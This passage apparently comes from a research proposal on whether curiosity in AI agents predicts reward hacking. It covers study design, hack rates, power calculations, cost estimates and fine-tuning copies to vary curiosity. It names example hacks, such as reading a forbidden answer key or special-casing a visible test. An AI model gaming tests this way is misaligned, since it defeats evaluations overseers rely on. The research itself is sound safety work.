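Researchers would then measure hacking in separate tasks, with every model using the same scaffold and prompts. At least one hack should require finding information, such as reading a forbidden answer key, and at least one should not, such as writing a special case for a visible test. If curiosity leads to hacking by making agents look around, it should predict the first kind of hack better than the second. If it predicts both equally well, a more general cause, such as a weak tendency to follow instructions, would be more likely.

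The tasks should be difficult enough that most models hack in some runs and few hack in nearly all of them, to avoid the problem with EvilGenie and ImpossibleBench. About 100 runs per model would measure a hack rate of 50% to within 10 percentage points.

#### How many models

The number of models required depends on the size of the correlation, *r*. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the correlation, it is approximately

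n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh r)² + 3

where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. A correlation of 0.5 requires about 29 models, and a correlation of 0.3 requires about 85.

Imprecise measures increase these numbers:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of curiosity score × reliability of hacking score)

If both scores had a reliability of 0.64, the same as Ho and colleagues' questionnaire, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.32, and the study would need about 75 models to detect it.

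The models also need to be reasonably independent. Ten versions of one model may share most of their training, so they provide much less evidence than ten models from different developers. Contreras's 25 models came from 17 developers, so a sample of about the right size and variety is feasible, at least for a questionnaire. Running agents costs much more. Thaman puts the cost of one run at $5 to $50, so 100 runs on each of 29 models would cost about $15,000 to $145,000.

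#### Differences within a model

Even a large comparison between models could be misleading about how making one model more curious affects its reward hacking. For example, careful developers might train their models both to investigate thoroughly and to obey rules. More curious models would then hack less on average, even if making any one of them more curious would lead it to hack more.

Researchers should therefore also vary curiosity within each model, for example by fine-tuning copies to value useless information by different amounts. Prompts are easier to change, but an instruction to investigate everything could also be read as permission to open the answer key. Researchers can then compare each fine-tuned copy's hack rate with the average for its own model, which removes stable differences between developers, such as their safety training.

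Finally, the curiosity score should improve predictions of hacking in models that the researchers did not use to find the relationship, preferably models from other developers. It should also improve predictions that already use capability, reward-seeking and a short test of hacking. If it doesn't, developers who want to know whether a model will cheat would do better to test for cheating directly.
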